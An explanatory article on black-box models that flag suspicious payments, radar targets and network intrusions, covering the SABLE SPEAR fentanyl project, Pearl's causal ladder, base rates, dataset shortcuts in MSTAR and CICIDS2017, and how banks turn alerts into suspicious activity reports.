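# Black-box models that flag illicit transactions, military targets and cyberattacks without giving a reason

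## What does it mean for a model to flag something without giving a reason?

Banks, intelligence agencies and computer security teams use statistical models to sort through more records than people could read. These models often produce flags, which mark a payment, an object in a satellite image or a stretch of network traffic for attention or action. Many of the models are black boxes, meaning their users cannot follow how an input leads to an output, either because the process is too complex or because someone keeps it secret. An analyst who receives a flag from a black box may learn that a payment is suspicious or that a vehicle is a missile launcher, but does not get the reasons a human colleague would normally give.

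### SABLE SPEAR

A US project on fentanyl trafficking is one example of such claims in practice. *Lessons from SABLE SPEAR* (Dudley, 2021) described it in the CIA's journal, Studies in Intelligence. Dudley was a division chief at the Defense Intelligence Agency and had accepted the agency's award for the project on the team's behalf, so his account is a sponsor's. A team under Brian Drake, who led the agency's work on the fentanyl trade, asked a small Silicon Valley company to uncover the networks that distribute the drug, using only open sources. *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (Bajak, 2024) named the company as Rhombus Power. The data included 43 million websites, eight million cargo receipts and a billion satellite images, according to Defense One's report of a talk by Drake, *Military Scientists Harness AI To Fight Synthetic Opioids* (2019).

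Four months later the company presented its first findings. By Dudley's account, it had identified twice as many companies and five times as many people engaged in illicit activity as the agency's analysts had, and ten times as many illicit activities.

Accounts differ on the baseline for these percentages. Dudley presents them as a comparison with the analysts' own output. Defense One reported the same figures as growth over the roughly four months since Drake had hired contractors to scale the program up. Van Dam (2019), in *Defense Intelligence Agency uses artificial intelligence to confront opioid crisis*, the agency's own news story, dated the 900 percent rise from the start of the program. None of these accounts gives absolute numbers.

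More importantly, Dudley does not report how many of the entities were false positives, meaning companies or people the system wrongly marked as illicit. The analysts who checked the output judged that some were, and their feedback was used to correct the algorithms, but Dudley does not say whether the percentages date from before or after the corrections. Without this information, a fivefold increase in names could mean that the system found five times as many traffickers, or that it added four innocent people for every trafficker on the analysts' original list.

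Some standard measures would tell these possibilities apart. Recall is the share of real cases that the model flags, the false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags, and precision is the share of flags that are correct. When real cases are rare, most flags can be wrong even if the false positive rate is low. Dudley's percentages only count flags, so they measure none of these. They suggest better recall if most of the extra flags were right, but the article gives no false positive rate or precision, and no counts of arrests or convictions from which to estimate either. Defense One reported that Drake also told his audience the system was producing more targets than law enforcement could act on. He meant this as a sign of success, but nobody finds out whether an unpursued lead was right, so the backlog would have made the error rate harder to learn.

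The team then ranked the people and companies it had found by a "criminality index". Someone who had posted 30 advertisements for fentanyl scored higher than someone who had posted four, and the score rose with the number of different crimes the entity appeared to have committed, such as selling cocaine or counterfeit documents as well. The arithmetic is easy to follow, but it measures the volume of apparent offending visible online, so a swindler who advertises heavily and never ships anything might rank above a careful wholesaler. Dudley nonetheless writes that the index set priorities for "validation and arrest" and not for extensive investigation, which means a lot depends on the validation.

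### Two kinds of reason, and the evidence trail

The agency secured one important safeguard by telling the company to "show its work" to the standard that intelligence analysts must meet when they cite evidence in a finished report. The company then gave Drake's team the material behind its characterisations to examine.

Suppose the system marks a firm as suspicious, and the material includes a mismatch like the one Drake described in his talk, where satellite images show a vacant field at the firm's business address. Someone who asks for "the reason" for the flag could mean three things. The reason inside the model is whichever features of the input made it produce this output, which might be the address or something on the firm's website that counted for more. The reason in the world is what actually caused the mismatch. Drake would take the vacant field as a strong indicator of "denial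 and deception", and he may well be right, but a clerical error or an outdated registration for a demolished building would produce the same mismatch. The evidence trail is the set of records behind the claim, here the business listing and the image, which a person can inspect whether or not anyone understands the model.

People can have any one of these without the others. A bank that flags every payment above $10,000 to a new recipient knows why each flag appears but not whether anyone is laundering money. SABLE SPEAR's users, by contrast, had records to look at, but Dudley's article does not describe the algorithms that picked out those records, and the records alone did not establish what caused the pattern.

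Another of Drake's examples in Defense One's report shows how wide that last gap can be. He said that web developers are lazy and reuse their work when they build five or six sites for five or six customers, so distinctive code, like a tool mark, can reveal that five apparently separate sites belong to "the same nefarious network". The shared code is good evidence that one developer built all five sites, but it doesn't establish that their owners work together. As Drake's own description implies, they could be unconnected customers of the same developer.

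An evidence trail can also fail at its last step, when software summarizes the records. Dudley proposes that software could assemble the traced records into "charge sheets" fit for legal proceedings. Bajak reported that the company had used generative AI to produce evidence summaries for potential criminal cases. Its output sometimes includes invented details, so a summary belongs to the trail only if the reader can trace each sentence back to an original record.

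### How a flag arises

Suppose a $40,000 payment reaches the account of a small furniture importer and leaves for a foreign account within an hour. Before a model can process the payment, developers have to turn it into features, which are measurable properties such as the amount, the number of minutes the money stayed in the account, the age of the account, the destination, and the number of earlier payments to the same recipient.

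One way to get from features to a flag is a classifier. Its developers collect a large number of past cases and attach a label to each, for instance "suspicious" or "not suspicious". In a bank these labels often come from investigators' earlier decisions, so they record what people noticed and believed, and some launderers will sit in the data under the label "not suspicious". Training then adjusts the model's internal weights until its scores on the past cases match the labels as closely as possible. In logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, the computer multiplies each feature x by a weight w, adds up the results together with a constant b, and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

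score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ))

A positive weight on quick departure raises the importer's score, and a negative weight on the age of the account lowers it. With five features, anyone can see from the weights why the model gave that score. A neural network repeats the multiplying and adding through many layers, with thousands or millions of weights, and usually no single weight is the reason for the score.

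A score becomes a flag only because someone set a threshold. If the bank flags everything above 0.8, the importer's payment goes to an analyst at 0.81 and passes unnoticed at 0.79. A lower threshold flags more launderers and more honest customers. Where to set it depends on how much a missed case costs and how many analysts the bank employs, neither of which has anything to do with the importer. An analyst who sees the flag without the score cannot tell whether the case is borderline or extreme.

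Anomaly detection works without labels. The computer builds a description of past behaviour and flags whatever departs from it. If the importer's incoming payments have averaged $5,000, with a standard deviation (a measure of their usual spread) of $1,000, then a payment of $40,000 is 35 standard deviations above the average and almost any detector will flag it. The flag means only that the payment is unusual for this customer, and a legitimate payment of the same size, such as the proceeds from selling a warehouse, would also be flagged.

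Classifiers and anomaly detectors fail on different cases. A classifier picks out payments that resemble crimes investigators have already recognised, so it may miss a scheme unlike any of them. An anomaly detector can catch the new scheme, but it may miss an old one that has run so long that it counts as the customer's normal behaviour. SABLE SPEAR seems to have drawn on both ideas. Dudley describes software that worked out the "associative signatures" of an illicit actor and then searched the internet for more of the same, and Defense One describes a hunt for anomalies between business records and satellite photographs.

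### Pearl's three rungs

To explain to their superiors what the system was doing, Dudley and his colleagues used a scheme by Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels, which he elsewhere calls the rungs of a ladder. Information from a lower rung is not enough to answer a question on a higher one.

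The lowest rung, association, concerns how seeing one thing should change one's belief in another. Pearl writes it as P(y|x), the probability of y given that one has observed x. In the importer's case, a bank with good records can estimate this by counting how many of the past payments that left within an hour turned out to be laundering.

The second rung is intervention, P(y|do(x)), the probability of y if someone makes x happen. For example, a bank might want to know what would happen to laundering if it held every such payment for a day. The bank can't settle this from past records, because launderers would react to the new rule. Pearl gives the example of a shop that wants to know what would happen if it doubled a price, but whose sales data come from customers who faced other prices under other conditions.

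The top rung is the counterfactual, P(yₓ|x′, y′), the probability that y would have happened under x, given that x′ and y′ actually happened. The importer's money left within the hour, and the counterfactual question is whether it would have left so fast if the firm had only been paying a supplier. Pearl puts the question "Why?" on this rung, and people mean this question when they ask for the reason in the world.

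A classifier trained on past cases stays on the first rung, association, because it is trained only to match a record of what happened. Pearl argues that the same is true of any system that optimises some property of the observed data without reference to anything outside the data, however sophisticated its objective. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) proves that even an arbitrarily complex neural network cannot predict the effects of interventions from observational data alone.

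Different causes can produce identical records. Launderers may move money within the hour because their scheme depends on speed, in which case a one-day hold would drive them off. Or they may do it only because the bank's app sends payments instantly by default, in which case a hold would change nothing. Both explanations could produce the same rows in the bank's database, and a model that fits those rows perfectly would fit both. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) credits Elias Bareinboim and colleagues with the general theorem that this problem arises for almost all causal models. Xia and colleagues get around it by adding assumptions from outside the records about what causes what, drawn as arrows between variables in a diagram.

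The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to Pearl's ladder, arguing that the definition of an intervention already involves counterfactual reasoning, which blurs the line between the upper two rungs. *Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals* (2023) takes up his objection and redraws the line. It separates a simpler class of counterfactuals, for which it is enough to know which variables influence which, from the rest, which typically require full knowledge of the causal laws. The dispute concerns only the upper two rungs, so the classifier stays on the first.

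Association, the first rung, is good enough for many purposes. *TRACE* (2026) lists screening and prediction among its proper uses, while holding that association cannot by itself authorise an intervention. A bank needs little more than a reliable correlation to decide which payments its staff should read first, but a correlation alone does not justify freezing the importer's account.

Dudley accepts most of this. He places SABLE SPEAR on the first rung, calls for investment in causal models to reach the second, and leaves counterfactuals to human analysts. Yet he writes that software could determine the effects of removing a trafficker from a network by learning from earlier cases of similar entities leaving similar networks. This would use first-rung data to answer a second-rung question, and traffickers who retired, were outcompeted or fled may have left very different gaps from those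 that an arrest would leave. Dudley and Clopper (2023), in *The Prevailing Narratives About Open-Source Intelligence Are Misguided*, later proposed a simpler division of labour, in which algorithms resolve the empirical "what" and analysts validate it and supply the "so what". Their examples of a "what" include an advertisement for illicit fentanyl and a person who is a foreign intelligence officer. Anyone can read the advertisement, but someone usually has to infer that a person is an intelligence officer, and a model that flags the person has found only a resemblance to one.

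### Why the reason may be missing

Linda Weissgold, a former CIA deputy director of analysis, told Bajak that no president is likely to accept "I don't know, the black box just told me so" as an answer from the intelligence community. What an agency can do about a model that gives no reason depends on why the model is opaque.

Sometimes a model is too complex to explain. The vendor may hand over every weight in a neural network and still be unable to say why one payment scored 0.81. The options are to use a simpler model, to use a separate method to estimate afterwards how much each feature contributed, or to compare the model's flags with known answers without examining its inner workings.

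Trade secrecy is a different problem, because someone outside the agency may understand the model fully. The CIA's text-generating assistant, Osiris, uses models from several commercial providers. Nand Mulchandani, the agency's chief technology officer, declined to tell Bajak which companies supply them. When a supplier keeps its methods secret, the remedy is contractual or legal: a right of audit, an inspector bound to confidentiality, or an instruction like the one in SABLE SPEAR to deliver the evidence along with the result. Even after disclosure, the model may be too complex for anyone to follow.

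With classified material, the reason may be simple and the government may already have it, but the person who receives the flag is not allowed to see it, at least in that place or on that device. Clearance, a secure room or a declassified summary can solve this without any machine learning research. Bajak describes a small example from Weissgold's time at the CIA. Software alerted analysts outside working hours to developments that might matter, but the description of what had happened was classified, so the analysts learned only that they needed to come in and look at something.

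## Why can a model with good test scores still produce mostly bad flags?

A supplier that can't or won't give reasons for its model's flags may offer test results instead. Suppose it reports that the model caught 90% of the illicit payments in a trial and wrongly flagged only 1% of the innocent ones. Both figures can be correct even though more than 99% of the flags are wrong, if illicit payments are rare enough. The figures can also overstate how well the model will work elsewhere, if it relied on something that accompanied illicit payments only in the trial.

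### Rarity

Suppose a bank runs this model over 10 million transactions, of which 1 in 10,000 is illicit (the base rate). With a recall of 90%, the model flags 900 of the 1,000 illicit transactions. Its false positive rate is 1%, so it also flags 99,990 of the 9,999,000 innocent ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Innocent | 99,990 | 9,899,010 | 9,999,000 |
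| Total | 100,890 | 9,899,110 | 10,000,000 |

Precision is 900 divided by 100,890, or about 0.9%. An analyst working through the flags would open about 111 innocent transactions for every illicit one.

Overall accuracy doesn't show that most flags are false. The model is right about 99% of transactions, but a model that never flagged anything would be right about 99.99%. A trial can also make precision look too high if illicit transactions are more common in it than in real use. To get enough illicit cases to measure recall, a supplier may test the model on 1,000 illicit and 1,000 innocent transactions. The same model then produces 900 true flags and 10 false ones, a precision of 98.9%.

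Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, gives the same answer as the table. In its odds form, it reads:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a flag is if the transaction is illicit than if it is innocent, which here is 0.90 / 0.01 = 90. Before the flag, the odds that a transaction is illicit are 1 to 9,999. After it, they are:

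(1 / 9,999) × 90 ≈ 1 / 111

Odds of 1 to 111 correspond to a probability of about 0.9%. Using odds separates the model's contribution from the setting's. A likelihood ratio of 90 is strong evidence. If half of all transactions were illicit, a flag from this model would be right 98.9% of the time, as in the supplier's trial. But a ratio of 90 is too small to overcome starting odds of almost 10,000 to 1 against a transaction being illicit.

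For half the flags to be right, the likelihood ratio would have to be 9,999. If recall stays at 90%, the false positive rate must then fall to 0.90 / 9,999, or about 0.009%, which is one false flag for every 11,000 or so innocent transactions. Better recall alone would hardly help, because a model that caught every illicit transaction but kept the 1% false positive rate would have a likelihood ratio of 100 and a precision of about 1%. The bank would also struggle to confirm that a model had reached the target, because at that rate a trial with 10,000 innocent transactions would produce fewer than one false flag on average.

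The original model is still useful, because the 100,890 transactions it flags include 900 illicit ones, while the same number picked at random would include about ten.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument for computer security. He imagined a small installation with a few dozen users, whose machines write a million log records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in about ten records, so only 20 records in a million relate to an intrusion. Even if a detector flagged all 20 and had a false positive rate of only 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real. For two-thirds to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000. At that rate, lowering recall to a more realistic 70% reduces the share of real alarms only to about 58%.

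Axelsson calculated that the last detector would raise about 100 false alarms a day. A security officer might have time to check them, but he doubted that anyone would keep doing so. No experiments had tested this for intrusion detection, so he drew on studies of operators in places such as power stations, paper mills and large ships. These suggested to him that most people stop trusting an alarm long before half of its alerts are false. If he was right, low precision wastes staff time and also leads staff to ignore real alarms.

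Axelsson assumed his inputs because he found it hard to get figures for actual intrusions. He accepted that these assumptions fit some anomaly detectors less well, since an intruder using a stolen identity may behave unusually in many records, which makes the records worth flagging less rare. But he expected the general problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more log data without a matching rise in intrusions. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, returned to the argument and called for researchers to analyse false positives as deeply as true positives.

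### Shortcuts and the tank story

The calculation above assumes the 90% and the 1% are accurate, but both come from a test. A model can score very well on a test by relying on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the test data but has no stable link to what the model is meant to find.

The best-known example is a story about an army that trained a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. In Fraser's version (1998), all the photographs with tanks were taken on a cloudy day and all those without tanks on a sunny one, so the network had only learned to recognise the weather. Fraser added that the story might be apocryphal. A 1992 telling quoted in *Detecting Tanks* already called it a legend, and *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* concludes that it probably never happened. Researchers have since documented the same fault in real models, including some that recognise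 military vehicles.

### Radar images

Synthetic aperture radar produces images of the ground from radar echoes, at night and in any weather. The usual benchmark for recognising vehicles in such images is MSTAR, a public dataset that the US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, released in the late 1990s. It covers ten military vehicles, including tanks, armoured personnel carriers and a rocket launcher. In the standard test, a network trains on images taken with the radar pointing down at 17 degrees, then names the vehicles in images taken at 15 degrees. Deep networks name about 99% of them correctly.

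In the MSTAR radar dataset, the background, or clutter, is correlated between the training and test images. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), a survey of methods tested on MSTAR, listed this correlation among the dataset's major deficiencies.

Belloni, Aouf and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, measured how much a vehicle's surroundings, or clutter, mattered for one network. They trained it on complete images and then blacked out parts of the test images. The network identified 98% of the vehicles correctly from the whole image, 27% when they hid the vehicle, and 33% when they hid the clutter. The results varied a lot between vehicles. The network recognised the BTR70, an armoured personnel carrier, 70% of the time from the clutter alone but only 6% of the time from the vehicle alone. It recognised the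 ZSU, an air defence vehicle, 99% of the time from the vehicle alone.

These percentages probably overstate the fault, for two reasons that Belloni and colleagues raise. Some radar echoes bounce between a vehicle and the ground before they return, so the area around a vehicle can hold real information about its shape. A black patch also doesn't look like anything in the training images, so the network may sometimes have failed because the patch itself was unfamiliar.

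Networks also differ in how much they depend on the background. Belloni and colleagues trained a second network without randomly shifting the images, and for some vehicles it seemed to rely on the background more than on the vehicle. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) concluded that deep networks use both the vehicle and the background, while *Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP* (2022) reported a network that classified MSTAR vehicles from target information only. A score of 99% on MSTAR therefore doesn't show whether a network relies on the background.

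All of this work used one old dataset and mostly small networks. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026), a single-author preprint, checked whether newer data and models have solved the problem. The newer dataset, ATRNet-STAR, has 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes, and its creators had criticised MSTAR for using a single grass field. Shaya trained separate networks on whole images, on images with the vehicle blacked out, and on images with everything except the area around the vehicle blacked out. Each network was tested on the same kind of image it was trained on, so the black patches were no longer unfamiliar.

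| Test | Whole image | Background only | Vehicle only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, standard test | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, same scenes as in training | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

Even with no vehicle in the picture, a network named the correct vehicle type, out of 40, in 63.3% of cases. The shortcut is therefore available in the newer dataset, but a network given the whole image may not use it, since the vehicle alone also gives a high score.

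The test on new scenes is better evidence that networks use the background. For this test, Shaya's networks trained on images from two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil. The new scenes were a factory, a town and woodland. The network given whole images got 96.8% right on unseen images from the training scenes and 22.8% on the new ones. The network given only the vehicle scored 8 points higher on the new scenes, so including the background reduced accuracy there.

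Even so, the vehicle-only network fell from 94.7% to 30.8%, so removing the background recovered only a small part of the loss. Shaya kept an 80-pixel square around each vehicle, while the typical vehicle fits in a 45-pixel box, so the "vehicle only" images still included a good deal of terrain that may have influenced the network. It is unclear how much of the remaining drop comes from this terrain and how much from real differences in how vehicles look to radar in different places.

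Neither of two tests suggests that SARATR-X, a foundation model, solves the problem. A foundation model trains on a large general collection, in this case about 180,000 radar images, before anyone adapts it to a particular task. When Shaya tested it on images with the vehicle removed, it was 4 to 6 points more accurate than the network in the table, which had first trained on ordinary photographs. The two were about equally accurate on whole images from familiar scenes, so the standard score did not reveal this difference. On new scenes, SARATR-X got 16.8% right. Shaya suggests that training on radar images may teach a model a lot about terrain texture, but has not tested this. He tried only one foundation model with one training recipe. The dataset's creators found that SARATR-X did slightly better than the other network on new scenes, so the ranking of the two is uncertain.

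Detecting civilian trucks in a benchmark is different from detecting missile launchers, but military users have seen similar failures. For example, an experimental US Air Force targeting model turned out to be right only about 25% of the time.

### Network traffic

Research on intrusion detection has relied heavily on CICIDS2017, a dataset from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity. Its creators ran attack tools against a test network while software agents imitated ordinary users. They recorded the traffic as more than 2.8 million flows, each of which should correspond to one network connection. Several research groups have reported precision and recall above 99% on the dataset.

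Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021), in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, re-examined the raw traffic and the software that had processed it. The software treated a connection as finished when one side signalled that it had no more to send, although the other side still had to close its end. It then recorded the few remaining packets as a separate flow with the same label as the original connection. These fragments made up 25.9% of the dataset and contained nothing that could identify an attack.

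The labels had a different problem. The creators had marked traffic as an attack if it passed between the attacker's and the victim's addresses during a certain period, without checking what it contained. Many of these connections had failed before any attack took place. In the botnet category, for instance, the controlling computer rejected two out of three connection attempts from infected machines. Engelen and colleagues found that their random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, had learned to recognise failed connections instead of botnet traffic.

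The classifier's overall accuracy was 0.99, even though it found only 45% of the flows labelled as botnet traffic. Fewer than 2,000 of the dataset's millions of flows had that label, so missing them barely affected overall accuracy. After Engelen and colleagues rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the data, the classifier found 99% of the botnet flows, but overall accuracy was still 0.99.

High scores in a single category can be just as meaningless. One attack in the dataset was meant to overwhelm a web server by holding connections open, but it did not work because the dataset's creators used an outdated tool that sent the server requests to close them. The dataset contained about 230,000 flows from this attack, and the classifier recognised 99% of those in the test.

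Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, tested what such a classifier does when an attack changes slightly. They trained a random forest on the same dataset and tested it on Heartbleed, an attack that tricks a vulnerable server into revealing the contents of its memory. The classifier detected Heartbleed perfectly on data held back from training, although that data had only three Heartbleed samples. The researchers noticed that all the recorded attacks shared an incidental pattern that came from the way the lab had run them. They generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks with the same tool but without that pattern, and the classifier detected none of them.

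They found a different shortcut in a more elaborate intrusion detector, which had scored 0.999 on a combined measure of precision and recall. The harmless traffic in CICIDS2017 came from machines inside the test network and the attacks from machines outside it. The detector told them apart using a packet field that reflected this difference. On a real network, plenty of harmless traffic comes from outside, and some attackers are already inside.

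The most extreme example from Jacobs and colleagues is a neural network that distinguished encrypted VPN traffic from other traffic almost perfectly. In its dataset, about 90% of the VPN samples lacked a header that all the other samples had, so the network could sort them by file format. When the researchers scrambled the first 128 bytes of the samples, less than 18% of the input, the network did about as well as a coin toss.

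These findings concern research models and laboratory data from several years ago, so they don't establish how a current commercial detector performs. They do undermine the published scores as evidence that the methods work. Engelen and colleagues found the same kind of errors in the dataset's 2018 successor. Liu, Engelen and colleagues later reviewed both datasets in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (2022) and noted that researchers had used them extensively.

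### Payments

In the radar and network datasets, someone knew the ground truth, the correct answer for each case, because people had parked the vehicles and launched the attacks. A bank usually has only its investigators' past decisions to rely on.

Suppose a bank's customers include 1,000 launderers who deposit cash and 1,000 who use false invoices. Its investigators know a lot about cash, and have caught 400 of the cash launderers but only 20 of the invoice launderers. A model trained on these 420 cases will mostly learn what suspicious cash deposits look like. Suppose it learns this perfectly, and flags all 1,000 cash launderers but no invoice launderers or innocent customers.

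The model's recall is 95% (400 out of 420) when measured against the bank's labels, but its true recall is 50% because it misses everyone who uses false invoices. The labels also understate the model's precision. The 600 cash launderers whom investigators never caught have the label "innocent", so they count as false positives, and the measured precision is 40% even though every flag is correct. The bank can't fix either number by collecting more labels in the same way.

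The same process can teach a model to rely on a harmless characteristic. If investigators spent years concentrating on one branch or on customers who send money to one country, most of the known cases will involve that branch or country. The model may then treat either one as a sign of laundering, and this will raise its test score because the test labels come from the same investigators. When the bank uses the model's flags to decide whom to investigate next, most new cases will again come from where it was already looking, and the next version of the model will train on those cases.

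### Why a held-out test misses the problem

Developers normally keep part of their data out of training and test the model on it afterwards. This guards against a model that has memorised its training cases, but not against one that relies on a shortcut, because the test cases come from the same collection as the training cases. If every cloudy photograph in the collection has a tank in it, so will every cloudy photograph in a random quarter held out for testing.

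Suppose two models recognise military vehicles in images from a certain field. One relies on the vehicle's shape and the other on the ground, since each type of vehicle stood in its own corner. Each cue gives the right answer in 98% of the images, so both models will score about 98% on held-out images from that field. A larger test set from the same field would measure those scores more precisely, but it wouldn't show how well either model works elsewhere, which is what the user wants to know. Outside the field, the ground is unrelated to the type of vehicle, so the second model will do no better than guessing.

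Splitting the data at random can also distort test scores. Shaya points out that radar images of the same vehicle from neighbouring directions are almost identical. A random split can therefore put one in the training data and its near-copy in the test. The official version of the ATRNet-STAR test with familiar scenes divides the images at random, which may have raised all of its scores somewhat, including the 63.3% for images without a vehicle.

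Finding a shortcut therefore takes different data, such as Shaya's new scenes or the 1,000 new attacks that Jacobs and colleagues generated, or a deliberate change to the input, such as hiding the vehicle. A single confirmed shortcut shows that a test score is unreliable, but Jacobs and colleagues stress that failing to find one doesn't prove that a model can be trusted.

### Drift

A model without shortcuts can still perform worse after testing, because it was tested on past data. Drift is a change in the data or in people's behaviour that makes the test results a poor guide to the model's current performance. Suppose the bank with 10 million transactions introduces instant transfers, and honest customers start moving money on within an hour of receiving it, as launderers do. If this raises the false positive rate from 1% to 2%, false flags double to 199,980 and precision falls from 0.9%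 to about 0.45%, even though the model hasn't changed. Precision would fall by the same amount if the false positive rate stayed at 1% and the share of illicit transactions halved.

Changes in data collection can also have large effects. In a separate experiment, Shaya trained networks on radar images of vehicles from some angles and tested them on images from others, always with the same number of training images. Networks trained at a single angle got 83% to 89% of new images from that angle right. Across all the combinations he tried, average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees.

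Drift especially harms models that rely on shortcuts, because a quirk of one app or one laboratory can vanish with the next software update. A launderer's need to hide where money came from is a more lasting signal. Launderers and intruders also change their behaviour deliberately once they suspect they are being detected. An anomaly detector can keep up with some of these changes by constantly updating what it treats as normal, but Axelsson noted that this lets an attacker teach it that illegitimate activity is normal.

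## What happens when a bank's model flags a payment?

Suppose a bank's threshold is 0.8 and its model gives a score of 0.81 to the furniture importer's $40,000, which left its account within an hour of arriving. The flag adds an alert to the queue that the bank's investigators work through. If an investigator suspects a crime, the bank has to file a suspicious activity report, in which it explains to the authorities what happened and why it finds the activity suspicious. The model gives only a score, so the investigator has to work out the reason herself.

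### From alert to report

AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence agency, publishes indicators of possible crime that banks can build into their monitoring systems. Under its guidance, a match triggers further review but is not yet a suspicion, and a single indicator may mean little on its own. The bank must report once it reasonably suspects a link to a crime, even without proof.

The investigator moves from the first step to the second by collecting records of the importer's other payments, the details it gave when it opened the account, any messages to the bank, and outside sources such as news reports. Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues (2025) note in *Co-Investigator AI* that these records often sit in separate programs and that one report can take several hours. A US bank has 30 days from first detecting the activity to file the report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network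 (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, or up to 60 days if it can't identify a suspect.

Part of the report is a form for names, dates and amounts, and the rest is a written narrative. Adams & Reese's *SAR Quality Over Quantity* (2026), a law firm's interview with Maisha Horton of the US tax authority's criminal investigation arm, calls the narrative the most important element. A phrase like "suspected money laundering" does little to help her investigators. They want a timeline, any contact with the customer, departures from the customer's expected business, links to other accounts, and why the bank thinks the activity deserves attention. A good narrative also shows that the bank considered innocent explanations.

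A score of 0.81 provides none of this, so the investigator looks for her own grounds for suspicion. Suppose she finds that the importer opened its account six weeks ago, has never paid the foreign recipient before, and has no invoice for the transfer. She can put these facts in a report and attach the records. The police don't need to know whether the model relied on the same facts, because they are interested in the evidence and in what makes the payment suspicious.

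An investigator who looks for grounds after the model has flagged an account can make two mistakes. Most business accounts contain something odd if someone looks for long enough, and she may take a harmless oddity as confirmation that the model was right. Her report will then read as if the oddity had led the bank to suspect the importer, although the score came first. She may also close a correct alert if the model picked up a pattern across dozens of accounts and she looks at only one, where the payment seems ordinary.

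Often she won't find good grounds for suspicion but won't be able to rule out a crime either. According to the Wolfsberg Group (2024), an association of large international banks, banks have responded by gradually lowering their threshold for filing, and they report alerts whenever they can't fully verify that the transactions are legitimate. This "defensive" filing protects the bank from punishment for failing to report, but it is unlikely to help the police.

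### Rules and the models that replace them

Banks traditionally monitored payments with rules their staff wrote. A rule might flag any account that receives more than $10,000 and sends most of it on within a day. This rule would flag the importer too, but the investigator would know why.

Large banks can have hundreds of such rules. In American Banker's *When AI suspects money laundering, banks struggle to explain why* (around 2023), Ashvin Parmar of the consulting firm Capgemini said that rules left clear logs but became hard to update and flagged many legitimate payments. The Wolfsberg Group points out that launderers can also read the published lists of warning signs and plan around them.

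A bank can use a machine learning model as its main detector or add one to its existing rules, for example to rank alerts so that investigators see the most suspicious first. Banks keep their transaction data confidential, so much of the published evidence on how well this works comes from artificial data. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) mainly uses SynthAML, a collection of 16 million artificial transactions and 20,000 alerts generated from a statistical model of confidential data from Spar Nord, a Danish bank. The paper compares several methods of deciding which alerts to escalate for a full investigation. The last two columns below convert its results into numbers of alerts for every 1,000 that were really suspicious.

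| Method | Recall | Precision | Suspicious alerts escalated | Innocent alerts escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules or a simple score threshold | 78% | 18% | 780 | about 3,550 |
| Decision trees using features of each alert | 66% | 42% | 660 | about 910 |
| Neural network using the web of payments between accounts | 71% | 46% | 710 | about 830 |

The neural network escalated about three-quarters fewer innocent alerts than the rules, but it missed 70 more suspicious ones per 1,000. The table doesn't compare the methods on equal terms, because a stricter threshold would also have reduced the rules' false alarms. But the network also scored higher on a measure that covers all thresholds, with 0.69 against 0.41 for the rules.

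Central banks have reported gains from similar experiments. The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Hertha* (2025), carried out with the Bank of England, tested whether a payment system's data on transfers between many banks could reveal criminal networks that no single bank can see. Finextra reported that banks found 12% more illicit accounts with this help than without it. The test used 1.8 million artificial accounts and 308 million artificial transactions, and the comparison was with a model of banks working in isolation. According to the BIS Innovation Hub, an earlier project, Aurora, detected up to three times as much laundering through complex schemes and produced up to 80% fewer false positives. The comparison was with banks that worked separately and used rules, so the gain can't be credited to machine learning alone. The conclusion from Aurora's first phase was that real-world trials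 were still essential.

With artificial data, researchers can know which accounts are laundering money. But a simulated launderer can only use schemes that the designers knew about or that were in their source data. None of these figures measures how well a model would detect a scheme that no bank has recognised yet.

### Why banks seldom learn whether they were right

Once the bank files its report on the importer, the national financial intelligence unit decides whether to pass it to law enforcement. In 2022 Germany's unit received 337,186 reports and forwarded 15.3% of them, according to official figures that the Wolfsberg Group cites. Of the resulting cases on which the unit received feedback, 95% had closed without prosecution. If that rate held for all the forwarded reports, fewer than 1 in 100 of the reports the unit received led to a prosecution.

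The 99% figure isn't a false positive rate, because prosecutors also drop cases against guilty people when the evidence is too weak, and a report that isn't useful at first can help with a later investigation. The German figures also leave out every alert that a bank's investigators dismissed, so they are a poor measure of the monitoring systems' precision.

An individual bank usually knows even less. The Wolfsberg Group calls direct feedback from the authorities the best indicator of a report's value, but notes that some national units give only general feedback to the whole industry. The bank may never learn whether the police recognised the importer's foreign recipient or left the report unread.

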